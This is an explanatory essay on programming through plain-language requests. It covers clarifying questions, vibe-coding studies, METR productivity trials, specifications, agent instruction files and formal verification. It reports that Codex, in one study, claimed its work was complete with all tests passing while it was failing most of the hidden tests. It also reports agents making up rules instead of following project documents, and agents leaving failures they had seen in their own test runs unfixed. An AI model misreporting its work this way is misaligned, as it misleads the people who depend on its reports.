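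A clarifying question is useful when its answer changes the program. An older method, ClarifyGPT, has the model write several programs for the same request and asks a question when they behave differently. But programs can also differ because one of them has a bug. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 499 programming problems, 80 of them completely specified, and found that four out of five of ClarifyGPT's questions were unnecessary. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 asked fewer unnecessary questions but only 15 percent of the important ones.

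Their own method starts from the question. For the owner who wanted a daily report of the average order, the model writes three programs that use the mean and three that use the median, then runs all six on the same orders. The method keeps the question if at least two programs in each group agree and the two groups give different results, such as $100 and $14. It would drop a question about whether to use a loop, because the results would be the same.

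This raised GPT-5.5's share of important questions to 37 percent, and half of the questions it asked were useful. The models ran at low reasoning effort, so they could probably do better. The method also doesn't detect whether the owner cares about a difference in output. Sorting a list by name or by date changes the output, but she may be happy with either. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the agent to consider whether a real user would accept any valid option or probably has an unstated preference.

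The experiment closest to a real commission appeared in October 2026. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, based 100 tasks on software jobs from Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent first questioned a simulated client who knew all the requirements, then built the software without further help. It passed only if the software met every test. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 67 percent. Li and colleagues also tested two weaker models without any questions and with the complete requirements, which allows a comparison with the earlier benchmark:

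| Test and model | No questions | Allowed to ask | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues, databases: Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0% | 39.3% | 90.7% |
| Trinh and colleagues, databases: GPT-5.3-Codex | near 0% | 5.3% | 86.0% |
| Trinh and colleagues, code: Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0% | 9.4% | 69.1% |
| Li and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Li and colleagues: GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

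The newer agents recovered much more of what they were missing, but they had an easier job. They had instructions to clarify important details before they started, while the agents in the earlier test had to notice gaps in the middle of their work. The simulated client also knew all the requirements from the start, whereas in the real conversations behind the tasks, about 30 percent of the requirements missing from the first request came up only after the first quarter of the exchange. Depending on the model, the newer agents still misstated 3 to 6 percent of the requirements that the client had fully explained to them.

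These results support Brooker's claim that conversation can repair a vague request, though Li and colleagues compared the models only with each other, not with the freelancers who did the original jobs. In a comment that Linestarve later added to its post on ambiguity, a reader argued that people who work with an engineer know what to check because they have learned how she thinks and what she tends to suggest, but have much less sense of what an AI assistant will assume.

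### Gaps that nobody notices

Questions help only if someone sees the gap. The common bug in Paxos programs comes from the wording of *Paxos Made Simple*, a short explanation in plain English that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport published in 2001. Brooker (2021), in *The Bug in Paxos Made Simple*, describes a faulty version that he had written himself more than once. Imagine that three computers, A, B and C, have to agree on a value. The system has chosen one once two of them accept it. Before a program proposes a value, it picks a number and asks the computers to promise to ignore lower numbers. This can go wrong as follows:

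1. Proposer 1 picks the number 1, gets promises from A and B, and stalls.
2. Proposer 2 picks the number 100 and also gets promises from A and B.
3. Proposer 2 asks B and C to accept the value b. Both do, so the system has chosen b.
4. Proposer 1 wakes up and asks B and C to accept the value a. B refuses because of its promise. C never made one, so it accepts a and drops b.

Only B still holds b, so the system can forget its decision and make a different one, which is exactly what Paxos should prevent.

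Lamport instructs a proposer to send its value to the computers that made promises, in this case A and B. A programmer who follows that sentence to the letter avoids the bug. But the system copes better with failures if the proposer can send the value to other computers too. Programmers who reasonably allowed this needed a rule missing from Lamport's text to make it safe, namely that accepting a value also counts as a promise to refuse lower numbers.

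In *The Writings of Leslie Lamport*, Lamport recounts that Michael Deardeuff of Amazon told him in 2015 that a sentence in one of his papers was ambiguous. One reading of it gives a faulty algorithm, which Deardeuff had found in a number of programs on GitHub. Lamport has declined to correct the sentence or reveal which one it is. "Prose is not the way to precisely describe algorithms," he writes, and he refers programmers to his earlier, more precise paper.

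A formal notation would have forced Brooker to state the rule. When he wrote the faulty version in P, a language for modeling such systems, an automatic checker found the bug. But a formal specification doesn't guarantee correct programs. Raft, an alternative to Paxos, has one, and Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* reports bugs in every implementation the company had tested. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in finding bugs.

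Shop owners also leave out requirements they don't know about. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of an online checkout that keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that does what she asks will charge customers twice. Asking her wouldn't reveal the problem, because she hasn't read the logs.

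Liu and colleagues studied 100 real conversations with coding agents and found that 56 percent of the first requests left out something that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred from the project itself about half of the useful requirements that users added later.

One study tested whether agents find requirements that a request leaves out. It used 64 tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from files, records or experiments. The first request stated at most two of the five. Eight frontier models solved between 61 and 83 percent of the tasks when the request listed every requirement, but only 3 to 28 percent when it didn't. A simulated user then complained about the consequences, such as a double charge. After three chances to correct its work, the best model reached 62.5 percent.

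Most real requests are probably more detailed than these, and the eight models did not include GPT-6 Astra or any version of Claude. The failures are still informative: in a quarter of the 100 that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent made up a rule instead of following the one in the project's documents. In another 21, the agent's own test run showed the problem, but the agent never fixed it.

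Better models should make fewer mistakes like these, because the evidence they need is available. Ambiguity will shrink less than sensitivity to wording or variation between runs, because some of the missing information, such as whether an order on March 10 counts, is only in the owner's head and not in any log. A better model can recognize that it needs to ask her, but she may not know the answer until she sees a good customer's name on the list.

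## Who can program in plain language, and who gains

*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) describes a study in Zurich in which 100 students built small apps by typing requests to a model, without seeing any code. Students who knew more computer science tended to build better apps, as did students who wrote better, though to a lesser extent. The study tested a version of Jensen Huang's claim that everybody already knows the new programming language, which implies that studying computing should give little advantage.

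Professional programmers could already build software, so for them the question is whether AI tools save time. METR has run two randomized trials to test this. The second was harder to run because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

### Three apps and no code

Each student in Zurich took three tests and worked on three apps in a session of an hour and 45 minutes. The computer science test used pseudocode, so it didn't favor any programming language. For the writing test, students had 20 minutes to explain a technical concept to an educated reader from outside their field, and two graders marked each essay without knowing the writer's other results. The third test measured general reasoning with puzzles such as letter series and rotated shapes.

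The researchers gave students a working sample of each app to try instead of a written description, which students could have pasted into the prompt. The students had to describe what they saw. Two of the apps were realistic, a meal planner and a scheduler. The third was a toy app with deliberately obscure labels, so that the model could not infer its features from a name like "meal planner". Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code, which was hidden from the students. They tested the result and typed corrections, and a grader then rated each feature.

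On average, the apps earned 45 percent of the available points, and no student scored above 83 percent overall. The time limits partly explain these scores, since several students ran out of time when they were close to a correct solution.

The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they match perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one falls as the other rises. App scores had a correlation of 0.39 with computer science scores and 0.29 with writing scores. If the scores follow a bell curve and you pick two students at random, the one who is better at computer science will have built the better apps about 63 percent of the time, and the better writer will have done so about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the scores were unrelated.

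Squaring r gives the share of the differences in app scores that each test can account for by itself, which is about 15 percent for computer science and 8 percent for writing. Together, the two tests accounted for 20.8 percent. Adding computer science to writing raised the share by 12.5 percentage points, while adding writing to computer science raised it by 5.9, and in this sense computer science counted for about twice as much. Nearly four fifths of the differences between students had to do with something else, including luck and imperfect tests.

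General reasoning might explain some of these links, since it could help with computer science, essays and apps. When Thorgeirsson and colleagues adjusted for reasoning scores, the correlation for computer science fell to 0.28 but remained statistically significant. The correlation for writing fell to 0.19, which could be due to chance. Their reasoning test was not very reliable, though, so the adjustment removed only part of the influence of reasoning. General ability may still account for some of the apparent effect of computer science.

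Nobody saw any code, so being able to read it gave no advantage. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computing courses teach students to break a problem into parts, or give them useful vocabulary. Someone who has written programs may also think sooner about what a meal planner should do when no combination of meals fits the budget.

Practice with chatbots does not explain the advantage either, since students who used language models more frequently tended to build worse apps (r = −0.26). They also tended to write weaker essays, but the researchers cannot tell whether using the models harmed their writing or weak writers turn to models more often.

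### From students to everybody else

The study does not show that taking a computing course would make anyone better at vibe coding. A person who enjoys working out how systems behave might do well in the course and at building apps without either causing the other. To find out, researchers would have to teach computing to a randomly chosen half of a group and compare the apps the two halves build afterwards.

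The results are also hard to apply to people outside universities. Every participant had passed an introductory computing course, had already used language models for programming, and had advanced English. The study therefore compared people who knew some computer science with people who knew more. If the introductory course teaches the most useful part, someone who has never taken one could do much worse than any of these students. But a shop owner who builds a tool for her own shop has an advantage over the students, because she knows what the tool should do, whereas they were copying apps they had just seen for the first time.

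The experiment by Pickering and colleagues included people without programming experience, and programmers had only a modest advantage over them. But its tasks were much smaller than an app. A few sentences were enough to describe each task, so beginners had fewer details to forget.

### What beginners leave out

According to Thorgeirsson and colleagues, *Substance Beats Style*, a 2025 study of beginners' prompts by Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, found that the information in a prompt predicted success better than its technical vocabulary did. Replacing vague terms with more precise ones from other prompts made little difference. These results point to a different problem from Nielsen's articulation barrier, which suggests that people fail because they write badly.

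Some wrong words did matter, because they changed the meaning. Suppose a beginner wants a function that adds up the prices in an order, and asks it to "print" the total when it should "return" it. The model might write this:

```python
def order_total(prices):
    print(sum(prices))
```

Given prices of 4 and 6, the function displays 10 on the screen but does not pass it to the rest of the program. The function seems to work, but if another line adds the shipping cost to the total, the program stops with an error. A beginner may take both "print" and "return" to mean "give me the answer".

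When a prompt failed, beginners often reworded it without adding information, which rarely helped. A shop owner who asks for a discount for "good customers" and gets the wrong list might try "valued customers" or "our best customers" next. None of these phrases specifies which customers qualify. "Customers who spent more than $500 this year" does, and writing it takes no programming vocabulary.

Adding the right information is harder when the user can't see what is missing. In the map-making experiment, the less experienced programmers whose maps did not appear needed to know something about how the program worked, or to have a tool that could inspect it for them. Clear writing would not have helped them much.

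### Who checks the result

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who already vibe code. A third had no programming training, a third were novices, and a third were professional developers. The untrained group agreed most strongly that vibe coding lets them build software they could not have built otherwise, typically answering 5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3 for professionals. This is good evidence for Huang's claim about access, at least among people who have continued vibe coding.

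All three groups tended to agree that the code was useful for quick prototypes but often flawed. They differed in how they handled the flaws. About 45 percent of professionals said they always check the code before using it, and only the untrained group included people who never check it. Untrained users were also more likely than professionals to type another prompt when something broke, and to give up because they couldn't understand the code.

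Practice seems to matter more than job titles. When Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how long people had used the tools and how many hours a week they coded without them, the differences between the groups were no longer significant, but people who coded more by hand still checked more often. Nearly half of the untrained group never coded without AI, so they were not getting that practice.

The survey relies on people's own accounts of their habits, and its groups are approximate. Of 96 participants who classified themselves twice, about four weeks apart, a quarter picked a different group the second time. The survey also probably missed most people who tried vibe coding and gave up. An earlier review of 101 blog posts, articles and similar sources, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025), warned of a new group of vulnerable developers who can build a product but cannot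 repair it.

Most of the untrained users worked on hobby and personal projects, where a bug does little harm. But one in six had used vibe coding for production work at a job.

A one-day event at a Brazilian university shows how far beginners can get with help nearby. *Can you feel the vibes?* (Gama, Calegario and colleagues, 2025) describes a hackathon, a contest in which teams build software within a time limit, with 31 undergraduates in nine teams. The event lasted about nine hours, including instructions and final presentations. Of the 27 students who answered a questionnaire afterwards, 19 called their team's app mostly or completely functional, and only three thought it had no bugs.

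The students asked the event's mentors for no technical help, but many had a programmer on their own team. Only four of the 27 came from outside computing, and every student from another subject whom the researchers interviewed had worked in a mixed team. The event is therefore weak evidence of what non-programmers can do alone. Teams of computing students often used the generated code as a starting point and fixed the bugs by hand, which the other students would have found difficult.

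Students from outside computing contributed in other ways. Design students decided how people would use an app, and others worked on accessibility or on how to present the idea. One winning team built a map of safe places for LGBT people. Any student could have typed the same prompt, but the team said it had needed knowledge of its community that the models lacked.

### A school-trips app in Romanian

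Cristina Mancas, a primary school teacher in Bucharest with no background in software development, wanted an app to manage school trips. Christian Mancas, a database specialist at a Romanian university, had built her earlier apps, but this time she wrote most of the app's description herself, in Romanian, and gave it to Google AI Studio. Mancas and Mancas (2026) report in *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* that the app was ready in about seven minutes. Its menus and messages were in excellent Romanian, and its sample data included real Romanian schools and towns.

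Testing the app took the two of them more than 24 hours. The teacher had specified that no student could be born before 2014. The on-screen calendar enforced this, but the app accepted any year she typed, including one in the future. In one table of trip costs, the headings were shifted by a column and stood above the wrong figures. She had asked for a program in Microsoft Access, a database tool she knew well, but received a website made to look like an Access program.

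The app also failed to apply a rule that she had left out on purpose. A class exists for one school year, so it can only go on trips during that year. But the app let her move a 2025 class's monastery visit to 2030, and then to the year 1.

The case that Mancas and Mancas describe supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that almost anybody can vibe code. The teacher was a skilled user of Access and had just finished an online course on Google's AI tools. The database specialist added four technical requirements to her description to reduce the risk of serious bugs. One was "referential integrity", which means a record can only refer to records that exist. Without it, someone could delete a student's record and leave a payment that still refers to it. He also checked the database design, which she could not have done.

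He built a comparable app in Access by himself in about four hours. The seven minutes are impressive but are the wrong figure to compare with his four hours, because she could not rely on her app until somebody had tested it. His app needed testing too, and the paper does not report how long that took.

Romanian is also a fairly easy test for a language other than English, because models have had a lot of Romanian text to learn from. The result may not carry over to languages with little writing online, which models also translate poorly. The Zurich study does not show whether it would, because it admitted only students with advanced English.

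People can write their prompts in English as a second language instead, but the results may be worse. Thorgeirsson and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which grammatical errors significantly lowered models' performance on coding tasks, as did phrasing a request as a question. Today's models probably tolerate such errors better. A more lasting difficulty is that users with limited English may leave out a condition because they don't know how to express it.

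### Software that nobody would have paid for

The teacher's knowledge of school trips helped the project more than any programming vocabulary. Doctors are in a similar position, according to *Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026), a review by clinicians who took up the practice early. Hospitals have many small problems that no software company could profitably solve. One example in the review is a web app that gives a patient a personal medication schedule after an operation. A doctor who builds even a rough version can find out within days whether patients understand it.

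For people like these, the alternative to a flawed app is usually no app, so they may gain more from plain-language programming than professionals do, even if their programs are worse.

Ong and colleagues still recommend learning the basics of programming, including how to save earlier versions and how to judge whether code has a sensible structure. They also recommend stricter checks as the stakes rise. For a personal tool that handles no patient data, the builder's own testing may be enough. If a whole department uses a tool, a second person should review its logic and a named person should maintain it. They would not rely on vibe coding alone for anything that could harm a patient if it failed, which would seem to include their own medication schedule.

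### Experts with and without AI

In METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on open-source projects they already knew. They listed tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. This kept developers from choosing AI mainly for easy tasks, which would have made it look faster than it is. Fortune reported that the developers expected AI to speed them up, but that it slowed them down.

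In late 2025 METR ran a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they consider its data unreliable. The results of both trials, as METR (2026) gives them, were:

| | Change in time with AI | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
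| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

With the tools of early 2025, a task that took an hour by hand took about 71 minutes. For the returning developers in the second trial, it took about 49 minutes. Each interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. In the first trial, every effect in the interval is a slowdown. Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so those results alone are compatible with no effect.

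Even the first trial's average is a limited guide to how AI affects any one developer. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyzed the data and put the probability of a slowdown at 66 to 79 percent. Both large speedups and large slowdowns were possible with the same tools, which may be why developers' accounts of AI differ so much.

### The tasks that developers kept back

In the second trial, METR asked developers to do half of their tasks without AI. An increasing share refused to take part on those terms, so the people who expected the most from AI were the most likely to be missing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others.

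Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has one job like that and three others that take five hours each, with or without AI. The four jobs take 35 hours by hand and 17 with AI, so AI cuts the total roughly in half. If the developer submits only the other three jobs, they take 15 hours either way, and the trial shows no effect.

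METR noticed other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do by hand, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was busy and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Some also produced work of different quality in the two conditions, for example with more tests or documentation in one, which a comparison of times does not measure.

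METR thinks the second trial probably understates the benefit of AI, and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. It calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. The missing tasks make an increase plausible but don't show how large it was. Developers' own estimates are a poor substitute, since the first group was wrong even about whether AI would help.

### Newer measurements

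A later experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published November 30, 2026), avoided both kinds of refusal. Everyone had AI, and everyone worked on the same task, so nobody could hold back the jobs that suited AI best. METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

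This is strong progress between two models released in the same year. But the comparison does not measure how long people would have needed without AI, and it covers only one task. The goal of that task, a faster program, is clear and easy to measure, so it involves little of the interpretation that made the shop owner's requests difficult.

METR has also studied a whole laboratory, Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.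 The estimate also measures model progress, which depends on much more than how quickly engineers write code.

### How many people use these tools

METR's difficulty in finding people who would work without AI fits the survey figures. In Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, which Fawzy and colleagues cite, 84 percent of respondents used AI tools in their work or planned to, up from 76 percent a year earlier. Among professional developers, 51 percent used them every day. Yet only 33 percent of developers trusted the output to be accurate. Developers can distrust a model's code and still use it daily if checking it takes less time than writing their own. The figures are more than a year old and come from people who chose to respond.

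Records of actual work don't rely on people's memories. In February 2026, METR put Claude Code's share of commits (saved changes to a project) on GitHub at about 4 percent. The share for all AI tools must have been higher, since Claude Code is only one company's tool, but counting commits doesn't show which were useful.

Most of the available numbers on people who don't program come from companies that sell to them. Replit, whose platform builds apps from prompts, reports more than 40 million users, and its chief executive has said that 75 percent of its customers never write a line of code. Even if accurate, these figures do not measure how many of those customers ended up with a working program.

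### Faster coding and finished software

Developers who write code faster don't necessarily finish software faster, because other people usually have to review the code. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They compared companies that had just adopted a tool with others that had not yet done so, so they could separate the tool's effect from industry-wide changes.

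Both coding assistants and agents made developers more productive at coding, but the gains did not fully carry over to how much software their companies produced or how many people they employed. With agents, the obstacle was review, as reviewers took longer, wrote more comments, and sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

Along with delays in review, faster coding may lead to slower development later. Fawzy and colleagues cite a study of open-source projects that adopted a coding agent. The projects sped up at first, but their code became more complex and drew more warnings from automatic checkers, and these problems were associated with slower development afterward. A trial that times single tasks would miss both the review delays and the later slowdown, because it stops timing when the developer finishes. A company that wants the full benefit of faster coding therefore also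 has to make review faster or find changes that need less of it.

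## Whether formal languages disappear or move out of sight

Reviewers could keep up with coding agents if nobody had to read the code. How realistic that is depends on what happens to formal languages. Models might carry out requests directly, without writing a program. Programs might still exist but go unread, like the machine code compilers produce today. Or people might keep using formal notation wherever exactness matters.

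Each outcome would leave different evidence. If programs are disappearing, people should be using models for routine jobs that software does now, such as keeping a shop's accounts, at a tolerable price and error rate. If programs are still there but hidden, teams should be able to maintain software for years without opening the code. If formal notation is going to stay in use, people should still choose to write queries, types or precise specifications even when a model could save them the effort.

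### A model as the running program

A few developers have tried doing without a program. In *The model IS the backend*, Friend (2026) describes an app that a teammate wrote for their ultimate frisbee team. It kept score and worked out who should play next, but after two years of improvements it still failed when someone arrived late or got injured. Friend built a version with no rules in code. Each tap on the screen sends a model the current score and players, the requested change, and an English description of how the app should behave. The model returns the updated data.

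This version accepted changes nobody had planned for. When Friend asked aloud, it set a team's score to 13, replaced the next players with Marvel characters and put an emoji beside each name. But each tap took 5 to 10 seconds, and the model very often got the simple rotation rules wrong. In one recording it put eight players on the field, one too many.

Faster models will shorten the wait that led Friend to switch to a smaller model, and better ones will make fewer mistakes. But in a design like this, each reply becomes the starting point for the next request, so an error stays in the data until someone notices it. If a model gets each update right 99 percent of the time and a game has 60 updates, the chance of a game without errors is about 55 percent.

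In *Why write code if the LLM can just do the thing?*, samrolken describes a contact manager with no application code. It worked, but each request took 30 to 60 seconds and cost 5 cents, and the pages looked different from one request to the next. At that price, a shop with 10,000 page views a day would pay $500 a day. *undt* generates an entire website from a written description and discards it when the program stops.

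These are hobby projects, and all still rely on ordinary code for things like the screen, the database or the web server. Models already do some jobs directly, such as summarizing an article, because nobody could write a program for them. For routine record-keeping, it is usually cheaper to have a model write a program once and then run the program thousands of times.

### Code that nobody writes or reads

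People are clearly writing less code by hand. Karpathy had almost stopped by March 2026, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in February that Claude Code alone was writing about 4 percent of public commits on GitHub. Neither is evidence of whether people read the code that models write.

*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 people who work with coding agents how they check the results. Nearly all relied on tests that agents wrote, and only some also read the code. One said of a thousand-line change, "I'm not reading it". The participants volunteered to talk about a new way of working, so they are probably less traditional than most programmers. Fawzy and colleagues likewise found that fewer than half of the professionals they surveyed always check the code.

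GitHub's figures suggest that programmers are not drifting toward languages that require less formal detail, as they might if it no longer mattered. In August 2025, TypeScript overtook Python and JavaScript to become the language with the most monthly contributors on GitHub. TypeScript is JavaScript with types, which are labels for the kind of data each part of a program accepts. A checker uses them to find mismatches before the program runs, and an agent can use the error messages to correct its code. But TypeScript was growing before agents became common, and popular web tools set up new projects in it by default, so its rise is only weak evidence of what agents have changed.

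### Specifications with tests attached

Many people who stop writing code start writing specifications instead. In spec-driven development, a person describes what the software must do, usually with an agent's help, and the agent builds it from that description. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro lead the user from a specification to a plan, a list of tasks and finally the code. The shop owner's request to email a discount code left ten choices open. A specification might settle most of them like this:

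```text
Discount for inactive customers

1. A customer is inactive if she has completed at least one order,
   but none that she placed on or after March 1, 2026.
2. Each inactive customer gets one email with a code for 10 percent off.
3. The code works once, expires on December 31, 2026,
   and does not apply to sale items.
```

Acceptance tests then give examples that the finished software must get right. Gherkin, a common format for them, uses the words Given, When and Then:

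```gherkin
Scenario: The only recent order was canceled
  Given Okafor completed an order on January 12, 2026
  And Okafor canceled an order placed on May 3, 2026
  When the shop sends the discount emails
  Then Okafor receives one code
```

The owner can read this test and object if she disagrees. A computer can also run it, but only because a programmer or an agent has written a small function for each kind of line. If someone changes the last line to "Then Okafor gets a code", the test stops working until somebody adds support for that wording. The English in the test is as restricted as COBOL's, though an agent can now keep the functions up to date.

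*Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) describes different ways to treat a specification once the code works. Some teams abandon it, and others update it along with the code. A few edit only the specification and regenerate the code after each change. Car makers already do this with Simulink, where engineers draw control systems and generate C code that nobody edits by hand. Tessl, a newer tool, tries to do the same for software in general. But a Simulink drawing is itself in a formal language. The C code could move out of sight because engineers had another exact notation that they found easier to work with.

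Agarwal and colleagues found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, almost all of them from 2025 or later. One app generator created 13,749 of the repositories. In a sample of 266 more established projects, they estimate that 78 percent of the specifications included details of how to build the software, although users of the two most popular tools are instructed to leave such details out. Three quarters of those specifications named things like particular functions, files or data structures. Gonzalez had observed the same thing in OpenAI's specification for Symphony.

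Details in a specification can go out of date when the code changes. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, the specification requires the software to log users out after 30 minutes, but a later change to the code makes it 60. An automatic check can detect the mismatch but can't determine which number is right.

Most participants in the study thought that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this from the effect of better models. One team that compared working with and without specifications used two to three times as many tokens with them, took about twice as long, and could not show that the code had improved. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from having to decide what you want. To test this, they propose an experiment in which some developers write a specification that the agent never sees.

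### Instructions and permissions

Many projects also have an instruction file for agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, so developers don't have to repeat the same rules in every session. *Agent READMEs* (2025) gives a 21-line example from a bioinformatics project, covering which commands to run, how to format code and where files belong.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested such files on 138 tasks from 12 projects. Agents generally followed the instructions, but this did little to help them finish the tasks. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percent, which could be due to chance, and files written by models lowered it slightly. Using a file increased costs by more than 20 percent on average, partly because the agents ran more tests and explored more of the code. *Does the Agent's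 Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reports that the files tend to keep growing because people rarely delete old instructions.

A programming language has fixed rules for which of two conflicting definitions applies, but instruction files have no shared rule of this kind. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that Codex joins the files in order from a project's main folder down to the folder in use, so a more specific rule takes precedence only by coming later in the prompt. Other agents choose and combine files differently, so two agents can receive different instructions from the same project.

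An instruction also differs from a permission. If the shop owner writes "Never delete customer records" in the file, the agent is less likely to delete one but still can. If she gives the agent a database account that can only read records, the database will reject any command to delete them, whatever the model outputs. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested four coding agents and found that a rules file acted as advice, while a software gate blocked every forbidden request that reached it.

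To enforce a rule, software needs an exact condition to check, which many rules lack. A program can easily check that every file begins with a copyright notice, but "write friendly error messages" requires judgment. *TellOnce* (2026) turns simple rules without exceptions into program checks and has a model check those that need interpretation. It gives the agent rules that are clear but hard to check reliably only as guidance, and does not use rules that remain ambiguous. *ContextCov* (2026) likewise converts instructions into checks that give the agent feedback. An owner who wants a guarantee therefore has to express the rule in a form that software can enforce, or have someone else do it.

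### Prompts inside a program

Wagner and colleagues recommended mixing plain language with formal notation, and a system called Nightjar does this within a single program. The programmer writes a prompt in the middle of ordinary Python:

```python
@nightjar.fn
def handle(request, orders):
    """prompt
    Carry out <request> on <orders> and save a short reply as <:reply>.
    """
    print(reply)
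```

When Python reaches the prompt, a model carries it out. The angle brackets mark the variables the model can use, and the colon marks one it has to fill in. The model sends Nightjar requests to read or change particular pieces of data, and when the model finishes, Python continues with the next line. Without Nightjar, the programmer would have to convert the orders into text, define a format for the model's answer, and write code to apply that answer to the original data.

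The developers compared Nightjar programs with manually written ones on 25 small tasks. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* reports that the Nightjar versions were 39.6 percent shorter on average and had pass rates 4 to 19 percentage points higher. They took 0.4 to 4.3 times as long to run.

Those ranges combine two comparisons. Nightjar scored 4 or 7 points higher, depending on the model, than simple programs that only sent a prompt and used the answer, but it took more than three times as long. The 19-point gain and the shorter running times come from comparisons with programs that also let the model run code in a separate environment.

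One of the developers' examples suggests why accuracy improved. It used six plain-language requests to query or change a network of 25 research papers. The usual program had the model write out the whole network again after a change and passed 33 percent of the checks. Nightjar let the model change only the relevant entry and passed 83 percent. But with direct access, a misunderstood request can also damage the program's data, and the developers describe their protections as incomplete.

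Other researchers are designing new formal languages for programs that use models. *Agent-Native by Design* (2026) presents Jac, a language in which the programmer defines in code which steps a model can choose from and how each step uses the program's data. The model still chooses among those steps in plain language.

### What tests, types and proofs establish

Code can safely drop out of sight only if people have another way to tell whether it is right. The shop's 10 percent discount shows what the main kinds of check can do. Here it is in Lean, a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs that a computer can check:

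```lean
def discounted (price : Nat) : Nat := price - price / 10

theorem never_more (price : Nat) : discounted price ≤ price :=
  Nat.sub_le price (price / 10)
```

The first line takes a price in cents and subtracts a tenth of it, rounded down. "Nat" is the type of whole numbers from zero up, so Lean will reject a program that passes a customer's name to the function, but it can't detect a price entered in dollars instead of cents. A test could confirm that 2,000 cents becomes 1,800, but it would leave every other price unchecked.

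The theorem states that, for every price, the discounted price is never higher than the original, and the last line proves this from a known fact about subtraction. Lean checks the proof mechanically, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote it. Proofs therefore suit models well, because the owner can trust a long proof that nobody has read, as long as somebody has read the theorem.

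But if a model replaced the first line with a function that makes every price zero, the theorem would still be true and Lean would accept a proof of it. The theorem also doesn't cover sale items or who can use the code. A proof shows only that the function satisfies the formal statement, so the owner has to notice anything she wanted that the statement leaves out.

Tests have the same weakness. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (Burke, 2026) describes a system that keeps explanations, code and tests together in one file. Its sample program converts numbers to Roman numerals, and one check tries many numbers to make sure the result is never empty. A program that always returned "I" would pass that check but fail a separate test that 1994 becomes MCMXCIV. Burke argues that checks like these keep or gain value when agents write the code, because they give the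 agents automatic feedback, but he has not yet tested his system experimentally.

It also matters who writes the tests. Dhuri's rules file told agents to do exactly what each task asked, but also to add a safeguard against carrying out the same request twice. These rules conflicted on some tasks. Codex added the safeguard and scored 67.7 percent on hidden tests, compared with 99 percent without the file. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, even though it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. The tests Codex wrote itself had passed. In the hidden tests, the task took priority over the safeguard, but Codex had put the safeguard first, so the two sets of tests measured different readings of the same instructions.

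When one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, all three can contain the same misunderstanding. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend that a person write or approve the conditions for accepting the software, even if agents do the rest.

### Turning a policy into logic

Most people can't read a theorem in Lean, so they need help to check whether a formal statement matches what they meant. The method that Brooker recommended for written policies tries to provide that help. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes it as part of an Amazon service for checking chatbots' answers. A language model translates the policy into logical rules. Fixed templates, such as "if … then …", then turn the rules back into plain language for the customer to review, so no model can introduce an error at that stage.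 When a chatbot answers a question, three models separately translate the answer into logic. If the translations agree, a program called a solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules.

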